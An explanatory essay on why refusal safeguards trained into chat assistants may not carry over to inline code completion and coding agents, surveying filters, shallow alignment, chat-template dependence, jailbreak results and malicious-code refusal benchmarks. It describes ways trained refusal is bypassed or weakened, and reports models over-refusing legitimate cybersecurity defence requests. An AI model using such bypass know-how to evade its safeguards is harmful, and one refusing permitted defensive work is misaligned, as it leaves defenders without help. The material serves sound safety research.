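# Why safety restrictions on chat assistants may not carry over to code completion tools

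## Chat, inline completion and coding agents, and what can go wrong in each

Programmers get help from AI in three main ways. They can ask a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, a question and read the answer. They can work in a code editor while an inline completion tool suggests the next few lines, which they accept or ignore. Or they can give a whole task to a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads and edits a project's files and runs commands until it has a result. Companies train their chat assistants to refuse some requests, including requests for malicious software. This protection may not work when the same model, or a closely related one, completes a line of code or carries out a long task. That depends a good deal on how the tools differ.

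Completion is the oldest of the three. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI-assisted programming, traces it back to editor features that finished a single word or symbol. Around 2018 TabNine, and later GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions. In late 2022 ChatGPT made it possible to ask for code in plain language. Agents followed and spread quickly. In March 2025 the code editor Cursor still had two and a half times as many tab-completion users as agent users (InfoQ, 2026). By mid-2026, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 15,000 developers. These figures don't show that developers have stopped using completion.

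The same product often offers chat, inline completion and a coding agent. *Code with Me or for Me?*, a 2025 study of how automation changes developers' work, separates autocomplete and chat, which assist a developer who stays in command, from agents, which it says typically have no autocomplete. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the categories as converging, since Copilot has added an agent mode and Cursor has grown from a chat-based assistant into a full environment for agents. Both descriptions hold, because an agent doesn't autocomplete but the program that contains it may. A brand name such as "Copilot" is therefore a poor guide to which safeguards apply.

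### The model and the software around it

Each of these tools uses a language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text from a very large body of it, usually including code. After this first training, it is a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. Developers then use examples and ratings of good answers to teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, a step called alignment training. A content filter is a separate check on the model's input or output, and it can block text regardless of what the model would have done. An agent also needs a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, files and permissions.

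The difference between continuing a prompt and helping the user matters a lot for code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's first Codex model, a version of which powered GitHub Copilot. (OpenAI has since reused the name for an agent.) Codex was trained to predict the next piece of code and had no training in refusal. The paper describes it as better understood as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful (quotation marks in the original). From this, the OpenAI researchers drew the testable prediction that the model would continue confused code with more confused code, and insecure code with more insecure code, even when it was capable of better.

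### How the three kinds of tool work

GitHub is convenient for comparing the three kinds of tool because it sells all of them under one name and publishes a document on how each works and what its limits are.

Inline completion tools make suggestions as the developer types, without being asked. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions says the system collects the code around the cursor, snippets from other open tabs and the history of recent edits, then sends them to a model specialised for the task, which returns only code edits. The model may finish the line or write a new block. It may also predict where the developer will want to make the next change, perhaps some way from the cursor, and propose an insertion or deletion there. The file doesn't change until the developer accepts. Developers can also steer the tool by writing a comment in the code that describes what should come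 next, which is very close to making a request.

A chat assistant responds when a user asks a question. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat describes a system that combines the question with the earlier conversation and material such as open files. The model then answers in prose, code or both, and the user decides what to do with the answer. Even in the Windows Terminal, where the answer may be a command, the user has to click to insert it and then run it manually.

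GitHub has several coding agents. According to its *Application card* for Copilot agents, the cloud agent takes a task from an issue (a written bug report or feature request), a comment or a chat message. It can change code and run tests in its own temporary environment, then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes for a person to review. Another agent runs in the terminal on the developer's own machine. The card's overview says this agent needs explicit permission for every action, but a later section says users can grant it all permissions at once, and typically do in "autopilot" mode. Whether the developer sees an action before the agent carries it out therefore depends on the settings.

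| | Inline completion | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Typing in the editor | A person's written question | A task in an issue, comment or prompt |
| What goes into the model | Code near the cursor, snippets from open tabs, recent edits | The question, the conversation so far, open files | The task, project files, results of commands already run |
| What comes out | Code edits only | Prose, code or both | Changed files, executed commands, often a pull request |
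| Who sees it before it takes effect | The developer, one suggestion at a time | The user, who chooses what to copy or run | The user at each permission prompt, or a reviewer at the end |
| How much at a time | Part of a line up to a block | A fragment or a full answer | Changes across many files, over many steps |

In their survey, Jha and colleagues divide the same range of tools into six levels of autonomy, numbered from zero, based on what the tool may do without permission and what a human still approves. Autocomplete is level zero, writing code fragments in answer to a prompt is level one, and agents occupy levels two to five. The survey emphasizes the steps to levels three and four. At level three, the tool starts to execute actions, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server (a shared computer that assembles and tests the software). At level four, the human stops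 approving each step and reviews only the finished result. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same agent can be at level two when a developer approves every change and at level four when it runs unattended in the cloud.

The survey's description of autocomplete, at the bottom of that scale, already looks a little dated. It says autocomplete affects the line being written, but GitHub's tool now proposes deletions elsewhere in the codebase. The survey still seems right to place autocomplete at the bottom, because a person approves every edit, which is what matters for safety. However, people may not read edits carefully before approving them, and a permission prompt guarantees only that they had the chance to.

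### Two harms that need different tests

Two things can go wrong when a model writes code. One is misuse, where the user tries to get harmful software from the tool. The other is insecure code, where the user asks for ordinary software, such as a login page, and the tool writes it with a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

Refusal is a sensible response to misuse but not to insecure code, because someone who asks for a login page should get a secure one. Progress on one harm also does not imply progress on the other, since a model could decline every request for malware and still write exploitable login pages.

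Research often conflates whether a model refuses malicious requests with whether the code it writes is secure. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of prompts that researchers use to test whether models refuse to write malicious code. A refusal test, as they define it, sends the model explicitly malicious requests and records whether it refused or complied. A vulnerability test sends routine programming tasks and checks the resulting code for known types of weakness. The two tests use different prompts and labels, and make different assumptions about who is at fault. Yet Young and Moody found that a substantial share of the benchmarks presented as "code security" work test only for vulnerabilities, including CodeSecEval, SecRepoBench, RealSec-bench and ProSec.

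Both authors read the candidate papers in full and compared their decisions on which to include. Every disagreement at that stage was over whether a collection tested refusal of malicious requests or avoidance of vulnerable output, even though they had written that distinction into their own selection criteria. These disagreements are better evidence of the confusion than their general complaint. A claim that a model is "safe for code" could rest on either test, so a reader needs to know which one was used.

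Product terminology can also group harmful and insecure content together. GitHub's glossary for inline suggestions defines a content filter as a system that blocks "harmful, offensive, or insecure content", while the entry for Copilot Chat mentions only harmful content. This difference in wording doesn't establish whether the filters themselves differ.

A third problem is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in a file, web page or bug report and an agent treats it as an instruction. Here the user is the victim. Prompt injection has a large literature, which this comparison does not cover.

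### Both harms were on the list in 2021

The Codex paper had already described both harms, misuse and insecure output, in its hazard analysis, a structured attempt to list what could go wrong with the model.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". In their experiments the model was poor at writing complete malicious programs, but it could write components for them, such as a routine that encrypts all the files in a folder. Ransomware needs such a routine, but a backup program may need one too, so misuse is hard to judge from a fragment of code that often doesn't show its purpose. The researchers also consulted threat analysts and watched online forums, where they found enthusiasm for automated coding and no mention of using language models to develop malware. These findings are very weak evidence about the agents of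 2026, because Codex solved only 28.8% of a set of 164 short Python problems on its first attempt, and the researchers expected their conclusion to change with more powerful models.

The work on insecure code remains more relevant because it describes a mechanism. OpenAI's team asked Codex models of several sizes to write code that sets up RSA and AES encryption, and drew roughly 30,000 samples from five prompts. They counted a result as clearly insecure if the RSA key was shorter than 2,048 bits or if the AES code used a mode that cryptographers generally advise against. A significant fraction failed this lenient test, and across a tenfold range of model sizes, the larger models were not reliably better. In a related experiment, the models wrote worse code when the prompt began with subtly buggy examples than when it began with correct ones, and the gap widened as the models grew. An explicit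 instruction to write correct code helped only a little. One would expect this from a system that continues the text it is given, and it suggests that greater ability doesn't fix the problem by itself.

The proposed remedies followed the same division. Against insecure code, offensive output and over-reliance on the tool, the paper suggested documentation, careful interface design, code review and filters on the model's output. Against malicious use, it suggested vetting users, restricting what they may use the model for, monitoring them and limiting how fast they can send requests. Neither list includes refusal by the model. The closest the paper comes is a remark, in an appendix on bias, that developers might train a model not to respond to certain sensitive prompts. It describes a fully aligned code model as one that writes the best code it can, introduces no deliberate bugs and follows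 the user's instructions. Such a model would protect well against insecure code but would do nothing to stop a user who wants malware.

In 2021, the developer typed and the model continued the text, so there was hardly a conversation in which to refuse. Chat changed that, because people usually state a purpose when they write a request, and the model can explain why it won't help. With inline completion, the model sees much less stated purpose and has much less room to explain. GitHub instructs its inline model to give a set refusal to requests that may breach its policies, but a developer who is simply typing has made no request, and the model may return only code edits. An agent starts from a request, but may then work through dozens of files and commands where the original purpose is no longer obvious. Filters, account monitoring and code review can in principle operate whether or not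 there is a conversation.

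## How chat assistants refuse, and how refusal is measured

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for a program that secretly records everything another person types. A commercial chat product can stop this request at up to five points: an account check, a filter on the incoming text, the provider's written instructions to the model, the model's training, and a filter on the answer. The user may see much the same message in each case, but the safeguards respond to different things, and only some of them require a conversation.

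### From the account to the answer

Before any software examines a request, the provider knows something about the sender, such as who pays for the account, what it has asked for before and how fast its requests arrive. The provider can use this information to suspend an account or to give a known security company more freedom. Such checks can work the same way for chat, inline completion and coding agents, because they depend on who the user is, not on the text. They therefore reveal little about any single request. The person who wants the keystroke recorder, for example, may have had an unremarkable account for years.

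Chat assistants may also use an input filter, usually a smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe before the main model receives it. *SEALGuard* (2025), a paper on filters for Southeast Asian languages, gives Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation as examples and notes that they require no change to the model they protect. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), the most common arrangement is to block a harmful request on arrival and return a fixed refusal.

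Filtering requests and returning a fixed refusal makes an assistant safer but less useful. When the benchmark's researchers put Llama Guard in front of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the safety score rose from 91.5 to 96.8, but the utility score fell from 79.2 to 61.8. With an idealised "oracle" filter, safety reached 97.4 and utility dropped to 54.6. A more accurate filter doesn't remove the trade-off, because a fixed refusal also replaces careful answers the model might have given. Passing the request on with a warning instead of refusing it did better on utility (69.3 with Llama Guard) and slightly worse on safety (94.7). *Safety Context Injection* (2026) proposes a similar compromise, in which a separate checker blocks clearly dangerous requests and forwards the rest to the main model with safety notes.

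An input filter can work without a conversation, but only on text in which the harm is recognisable. It can block that text whatever the user is trying to do with it. Young and Moody (2026) found this by accident in *Code as a Weapon* when they asked five models to sort 6,675 malicious-code prompts into two types, a harmless task. The provider serving one of the models rejected 123 of the prompts under its content policy every time they were sent.

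The model receives the provider's instructions, known as the system prompt, as text along with the user's message. These instructions don't block anything by themselves, and their effect depends on the model and the wording. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports how often eight open models complied with a set of malicious instructions. An early Mistral model complied with 31% of them under one safety prompt and 70% under a shorter one. For Microsoft's Orca 2, the shorter prompt worked better, cutting compliance from 22% to 5%. Automatically tuning the first prompt lowered the average across the eight models from 9.8% to 1.6%. These models are old, but an instruction that works in one product may still not work in another.

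The model itself can also refuse, without anything outside it having to act. Alignment training changes the model's parameters so that a refusal becomes a more likely reply to a harmful request. The refusal is text that the model produces, so the output must have room for it.

Finally, an output filter examines what the model has written. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) argues that a perfect judge of the output would keep a model safe whatever the prompt. No such judge exists, so the researchers approximate one with a classifier that works on a numerical summary of a sentence's meaning. They define the whole method for sentences and paragraphs of natural language. Code is harder to judge because a fragment often doesn't show its purpose.

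| Safeguard | What it reads | Needs a stated request? | Needs a conversational turn? | Needs a prose answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Identity, permissions, past use | No | No | No |
| Input filter | The text on its way to the model | No, but the harm must be visible in the text | No, though many filters are built for user messages | No |
| System prompt | Nothing; the model reads it | Usually, since it tells the model which requests to decline | Usually, since chat formats give it its own place | Yes, if it asks the model to explain a refusal |
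| Trained refusal | The whole prompt and the answer so far | Usually | Often helps a great deal | Usually, since the refusal is itself prose |
| Output filter | The model's answer | No | No | Only if its designers built it for prose |

A chat assistant's refusals do not always come from the model itself. *RefusalBench*, a test using biology prompts, found that 19 leading models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of identical requests in May 2026. Access through Anthropic's systems was a strong predictor of refusal, and 99.8% of the strict refusals there carried the same safety-policy code. The paper therefore attributes the effect more to how users reach the model than to the model's parameters. If that is right, the same model could refuse far less in another product. Because the test used biology prompts, its percentages can't be assumed to hold for code.

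### Why trained refusal may not travel

Developers can extend account checks and filters to a new product by connecting them to it. Trained refusal carries over automatically with the model, but the model may not refuse in the new product. Researchers have offered several explanations for this, which are mostly compatible.

The broadest explanation of why safety training fails is mismatched generalisation, a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than a model's first training, so the model has abilities that safety training never touched. When a request falls in that gap, the model may understand it and carry it out without any sign of caution. *Jailbroken* also describes competing objectives, where the training to continue text or follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. Wei and colleagues built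 attacks from these two ideas that succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried against models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

Code seems a likely place for such a gap, because pretraining includes a lot of it, while safety examples mostly show a person asking for something and an assistant declining in prose. But Wei and colleagues worked through a chat interface and did not test code completion, so their result makes the gap plausible but doesn't show that it exists. The models they tested are also more than three years old. Their argument that has held up best is that scale alone won't solve the problem, because a larger model gains abilities that safety training then has to cover.

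A narrower explanation concerns where in the answer the refusal is learned. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safe behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer, which they called shallow safety alignment. If the answer gets past those tokens without a refusal, the model is much more likely to continue with harmful content. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why this happens even though developers train on complete refusals. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is a product of steps:

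log p(answer | request) = Σ log p(token *t* | request, tokens before *t*)

Training raises this sum. Take the refusal "I can't help with that request." Before alignment training, a model that receives a harmful request is unlikely to begin with "I can't", but once those words are there, it is likely to continue with "help with that". The later terms in the sum are therefore already close to their maximum, so nearly all the learning happens in the opening words. The same paper argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, since harmful text introduced later can also lead the model to continue it.

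An inline completion often begins in the middle of a function, where "I can't help with that" has no natural place. The text before the cursor is code, so the most consistent continuation is more code. OpenAI's researchers described this tendency in Codex in 2021. If the shallow-alignment account is right, trained refusal should be weak in this setting, but that is still an inference from chat models.

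The third explanation is the template that chat products wrap around each message, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that many aligned models rely too heavily on information gathered at these markers when classifying a request as safe or unsafe. Without the template, a model may classify the same request differently.

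Removing the chat template increases harmful answers more in some models than in others. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, with and without the template. Without it, the rate rose from 12.2% to 35.7% for a Llama model and from 17.7% to 32.1% for a Qwen model, but only from 11.6% to 14.5% for a Gemma model. All three still avoided giving harmful answers in most cases, so removing the chat format doesn't eliminate trained refusal. The Gemma result suggests that refusal doesn't have to depend strongly on the template.

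*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports a more hopeful reading. It examined the internal states of models including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss while they were producing harmful text. Using the internal state at the markers that open the assistant's turn, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. The internal state therefore still reflects the harm even when the text shows no recognition of it. The paper's defence inserts the marker again partway through an answer, reads the signal and halts the answer if necessary. A completion tool could in principle do the same if its model had gone through chat training and still responded to the marker, but a model trained only on code would have no such signal to recover.

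Further training can also weaken refusal. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), researchers gave a Llama 2 chat model extra training, including on school mathematics problems, and its safety declined under every template they tried. Chat-style templates were generally safer than plain-text ones. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues compared 32 models using 4.6 million calls and concluded that later training and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) can systematically weaken safety. If a provider makes its completion model by adapting a chat model, the adaptation itself may therefore remove some of the refusal behaviour.

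Li and colleagues also found that the three safest models they tested were all reasoning models, which work through a request before answering. They take this as proof of the value of built-in reasoning. I would put it less strongly, because two of the three are OpenAI's gpt-oss models and may rank so high because of OpenAI's safety training as a whole.

The obvious way to fill a gap in safety training is to train models on the missing cases. *PurpCode*, which its developers describe as the first open-source alignment method for reasoning about cyber safety, does this with safety rules for code. Its developers found the rules difficult to teach, partly because there are hundreds of them with very specific details, and partly because the model has to apply them in unfamiliar situations without refusing harmless questions. Even good training on code may leave another problem. Xu, Feng and colleagues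 (2026) point out in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* that the harmful purpose of a cybersecurity request often disappears into its technical content. The request may then state no harmful purpose for a model to refuse.

### What counts as harmful compliance

All of these explanations predict that refusal will be less reliable in some settings than in others. Testing this requires counting refusals, and researchers use methods that can give very different results.

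A lax criterion counts any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, while a strict one counts only answers containing something that would actually help the requester. If a model responds to the request for a keystroke recorder with twenty lines of code that don't run, only the lax criterion counts this as compliance. The lax criterion is useful for testing whether the safeguard worked. The strict one comes closer to measuring the danger, but it also makes an incompetent model look safe.

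Wei and colleagues used a fairly lax rule that counted any on-topic answer against the model, whatever its quality. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) has a model grade each answer on a scale. General information with nothing objectionable scores lower than related content with no precautions, and explicitly prohibited content scores at least 4. MalwareBench, a collection of malicious-code prompts, combines the approaches by recording whether the model refused and then grading the code on four levels, from irrelevant to fully working malware.

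JAWS-Bench, a test for coding agents, scores the same outputs in stages, from whether the agent complied to whether the code runs. With only a written prompt and an empty workspace, agents accepted 61% of the malicious requests on average, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. Someone could honestly report either number as the rate at which agents write malware, so the reported rate depends heavily on which stage is measured.

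Tests with the same name may differ. In the version on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, testers send each harmful request directly and a safety classifier judges the answer. The original test applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. A model will probably score better on the Stanford version. The lab marks its version as saturated, which usually means that the top scores are too close together to separate good models from very good ones. Direct harmful requests in a chat are the easiest case for trained refusal, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other cases.

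### Thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts

The same problem is worse for code. Young and Moody, whose review separates refusal tests from vulnerability tests, compared thirteen collections of prompts released between 2023 and 2025. Size is a poor guide to their value. Language models generated the 12,662 prompts in the largest collection, CySecBench, from a list of malicious terms. The smallest, JailbreakBench, has 100 prompts covering many kinds of misuse, and when Young and Moody later searched it for requests for executable code, they kept ten.

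They found that none of the thirteen reports a chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as Fleiss' kappa, for its refusal labels. Such a measure is useful because judges who label at random will still agree some of the time. If *P* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Without a statistic like this, a reader can't tell whether a refusal rate reflects the models or the habits of whoever labelled the answers.

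Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every item belongs to one category, because chance agreement, *E*, is then very high. If 99% of the labels are the same, *E* is about 0.98, and judges who agree 98% of the time get a kappa of roughly zero. This happened with four of the source collections in Young and Moody's *Code as a Weapon*, where average agreement between judges ranged from 0.850 to 0.989 but kappa was near zero or slightly negative. Refusal labels could easily have the same problem, since some models refuse almost everything in a test. Young and Moody recommend reporting plain agreement as well in such cases.

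MalwareBench came closest to checking its labels. It compared labels from language models with three experts' annotations of 300 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, and two other models agreed less than 70% of the time. If one label in five is wrong or disputable, a difference of a few points between two coding models means very little.

Refusal rates are not comparable across collections, because the collections used different models, prompts and labelling rules. According to the review, models refused nearly all of AdvBench's direct prompts, about 61% of MalwareBench's basic requests and under 29% of the prompts in RMCBench, which includes code-completion tasks. In CIRCLE, which asks models to run code that exhausts a computer's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of risky requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%.

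Benchmarks differ on what the model should do. One, Innoc2Scam-bench, contains 1,559 ordinary-looking developer requests and counts the output as malicious if the code includes the address of a known scam site. The user hasn't asked for anything harmful, so refusing would be odd. If the model includes such an address, it has made a mistake, so the test measures something much closer to insecure code than to misuse.

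### Questions about malware and requests for it

Prompts also differ in the kind of output requested. One person may ask how a keystroke recorder works, and another may ask for the program. The program may run as it is, whereas a reader would still have to turn an explanation into code. Young and Moody argue in *Code as a Weapon* that coding models should therefore meet a higher standard of refusal than general chat assistants.

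In their review, Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refused harmful questions almost every time but refused matched requests for code less often. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Mismatched generalisation would predict this, since a question about malware resembles ordinary safety training more than a programming task does.

The result is striking, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. It comes from the pair's own study, which does not appear to have been published by December 2026. The review doesn't identify the models or give each one's rates, and a gap of 4.5 points would mean something very different from one of 71.8. *Code as a Weapon* leaves the behaviour of coding models to separate work.

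Part of the gap may also reflect how familiar the models are with the prompts, rather than whether the prompts ask for prose or code. The 388 harmful questions that Young and Moody (2026) assembled for *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* all come from AdvBench, which has been public since 2023 and which, they note, researchers reuse very widely. Developers may well have trained their models on those questions or similar ones. The requests for code come from four collections, three of them newer. AdvBench contains both types of prompt, so a comparison restricted to it would help separate the two explanations, and the prompt bank makes that comparison possible.

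The distinction between requests for code and requests for knowledge looks sound. For the prompt bank, five language models sorted 3,133 prompts into the two types and agreed with a kappa of 0.876. For *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody kept one of the five, Qwen3-Coder-Next, and replaced the other four. The new panel's majority label matched the original panel's on 94.45% of the prompts. No human judges took part in either exercise, so the results show that language models draw the line consistently, but people might draw it elsewhere. When reading a claim about refusal, it is still worth asking which type of request the test contained.

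### Refusing the wrong people

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all of these tests. Developers have to balance refusals of harmful requests against false refusals of harmless ones, which is unusually difficult in security work because defenders use the same vocabulary as attackers.

Several tests measure false refusal directly. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 introduced a measure of how often models refuse harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble malicious ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with unsafe lookalikes. The scoring problem also affects these tests. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, a program looks for typical refusal phrases, so an answer that avoids those phrases but offers no real help would not count as a refusal.

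*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed refusal figures for cybersecurity. It analysed 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These models date from 2024, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

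Models most often refused requests about the work that mattered most. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities. They refused no requests about reading logs, which involves little attack-related language.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but they seem to be different requests, and someone analysing malware is likely both to use such words and to ask for more sensitive help. The published rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained these words. Another analysis in the paper found that keywords and claims of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole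 request predicted them well. The models were therefore probably responding to the general resemblance between defence and attack. This is hard to reconcile with a blog post on the same study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), which blames surface-level vocabulary.

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which the students said they were authorised defenders, but 13.7% when the researchers removed those statements from the same tasks. A model can't check such a claim, and attackers make it too, so some caution is understandable. Campbell suggests treating authorisation as a signal from the system instead of words in a prompt. That would move the decision to the account check, which can use evidence that the model doesn't have.

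The headline rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. The paper includes outright refusals, polite deflections and vague answers that avoid the practical details in its 12.2%. The blog post gives 12.2% as the rate of outright refusal alone and says that counting vague answers would raise it. Both cannot be right, and the difference matters because a vague answer may be no better than a refusal for a defender in the middle of an attack.

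Counting refusals does not fully measure how much refusal behaviour reduces a model's usefulness. In *Beyond Refusal* (2026), a Qwen model with its refusal behaviour removed was better at locating the relevant code in a security task, putting the right answer first 6.95% of the time, compared with 4.10% for the original. Both figures are very low, so they give little reason to remove refusals, but they do support the paper's recommendation to measure whether a security assistant responds, whether it is correct and whether an engineer can use the result.

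Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now combines the two kinds of error in one score. *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces the company's Safety Index, which is built from five evaluations and covered 56 models at launch. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusal. One evaluation tests whether refusals survive common attempts to get around them.

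For closed models, the index's testers use the provider's own service, including any filters it applies. They run open models locally without safety classifiers, because a determined attacker could do the same. This fairly represents what an attacker would face, but a closed model's lead over an open one may then come from its filters, and readers couldn't tell from the score alone whether its trained refusal is any better. The index also for now covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Many of the students' requests would fall outside that scope, since whether they are acceptable depends on who is asking and why.

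## How an inline suggestion is produced

An inline completion tool may call its model many times a minute, and each time the model returns an edit or nothing. How these calls work determines where a refusal could fit.

### From keystroke to accepted code

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, doesn't send the model a new request for every keystroke. According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the editor first checks whether the developer is typing what an earlier suggestion predicted, and if so keeps showing that suggestion. Otherwise it looks for a usable suggestion in its cache, and then for an unfinished request from the previous keystroke that is similar enough to reuse. It builds a new prompt only if all of these fail.

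GitHub Copilot's current prompt appears in Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a November technical report on the model that now produces Copilot's inline suggestions. The prompt contains snippets of code the developer has recently viewed, the current file with line numbers, a record of recent edits, the cursor position and a short instruction. The cursor position comes near the end because it changes with almost every keystroke. Everything before it can then stay the same between requests, so the model can reuse earlier computation.

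Under the instruction, the model should continue the developer's work, put edits near the cursor first, and return an empty response if it has no good edit. The published example includes no rule about harmful content, although GitHub's documentation mentions a set refusal. The example is only meant to illustrate the main components, so the product's prompt may contain more.

After the model responds, the editor corrects indentation, style and syntax and decides whether to show one line or several. GitHub also runs suggestions through content filters. New code at the cursor appears as ghost text, which is dimmed until the developer accepts it. If the change is elsewhere, an arrow in the margin points to it. The first next edit suggestions, released in February 2025, covered only a small window around the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds,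 2026) describes extending them to the whole file. The current model can also propose changes to other files.

According to VS Code's documentation, the developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or Escape to dismiss it, and can also accept only the next word or line. The developer can ignore the suggestion by continuing to type. In a small internal survey by Microsoft, six of the 16 people who commented reported friction, including suggestions that took over the Tab or Enter key, so some accepted edits may be accidental.

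### Filling in the middle

A model that writes from left to right has an obvious problem in the middle of a file, because it can't see what comes after the cursor. Fill-in-the-middle solves this by changing the order of the text and leaving the model's design alone. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, cut documents at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix. They then moved the middle to the end and put a special marker before each piece:

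(prefix, middle, suffix) → (prefix, suffix, middle)

By the time the model reaches the middle, it has already read the text on both sides. It still predicts one token at a time, and for the middle it learns

P(middle | prefix, suffix) = ∏ P(token *t* of the middle | prefix, suffix, middle tokens before *t*)

Each training document finishes with an end marker, which teaches the model to stop when the middle joins up with the suffix.

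Suppose a developer has written the first line of a function and, below it, some code that uses the result:

```python
def to_celsius(readings):
    

for city, degrees in to_celsius(readings).items():
    print(city, degrees)
```

The cursor is on the empty line. The prefix is the function's first line, and the suffix is the loop. The completion tool sends the prefix marker and the prefix, then the suffix marker and the suffix, and finally the middle marker with nothing after it. The model might continue with

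```python
return {city: (f - 32) * 5 / 9 for city, f in readings.items()}
```

and then the end marker. The tool removes the marker and offers the line at the cursor. With only the prefix to go on, the model could reasonably have returned a plain list of temperatures. The suffix shows that the result has to pair each city with its temperature, because the loop uses both.

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without rearranging half of the training documents. The rearranged documents taught the models to fill gaps without making them worse at left-to-right prediction. Teaching this skill later by fine-tuning a finished model took a lot of extra computation, so developers have good reason to teach it during initial training, before any alignment training.

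Fill-in-the-middle training makes a model more likely to produce the code that was removed from each training document, regardless of what that code does or whether it should exist. A model with only this training has not learned to decline. The closest it could come is to produce the end marker immediately, leaving the gap empty.

### Why chat templates get in the way

A chat template and a fill-in-the-middle prompt give the model conflicting cues about what to write next. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, after which the model is trained to answer the user. A fill-in-the-middle prompt ends with the marker for the middle, after which the model should write only the missing code. *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the standard fill-in-the-middle format can't be applied directly to chat models. Developers who want completions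 from a chat model usually describe the gap in ordinary language instead.

This often works badly. Zhang and colleagues report that completion performance drops by up to 59% from base models to their chat versions. The typical faults, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, are inserting code in the wrong place, repeating what comes before the cursor and overwriting what comes after it. Given the temperature example, a chat model might write out the whole function, including the first line, which is already in the file.

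The size of the problem depends on the model. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests measures how often a completion exactly matches the original code. The base version of DeepSeek-V3 did so in 61.9% of cases, while the chat version did so in only 39.0%, even with the best of three ordinary-language prompts. But Claude 4 Sonnet reached 57.5% with such prompts, slightly above a specialised Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters (57.1%). The conflict is therefore a practical obstacle that a sufficiently capable chat model can largely overcome.

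A different output format also helps. Zhang and colleagues have the model copy the code it will change and then write the replacement, which raised the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 from 39.0% to 56.1%. They want to use chat models for completion partly because of their safety training. The format also lets a model correct nearby mistakes, which fill-in-the-middle can't do because it only adds text to the gap. When the researchers planted errors around the gap, the two fill-in-the-middle models they tested produced an exact match in 0.0% of cases.

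Developers can also say what they want in a code comment, but a fill-in-the-middle model treats the comment as part of the prefix. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, argue that models therefore often fail to prioritize such instructions over the surrounding code. They added a separate instruction section to the format and trained two models to use it. With the same instructions, the average share of correct completions rose from 87.8% to 94.7% on short Python functions and from 14.7% to 20.7% on code from real projects.

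A completion format can include a request if its designers provide a place for one. Such a place might make it easier to teach a completion model to decline, but Sun and colleagues' training examples pair each instruction with code that fulfils it.

### How Microsoft trained Copilot's current model

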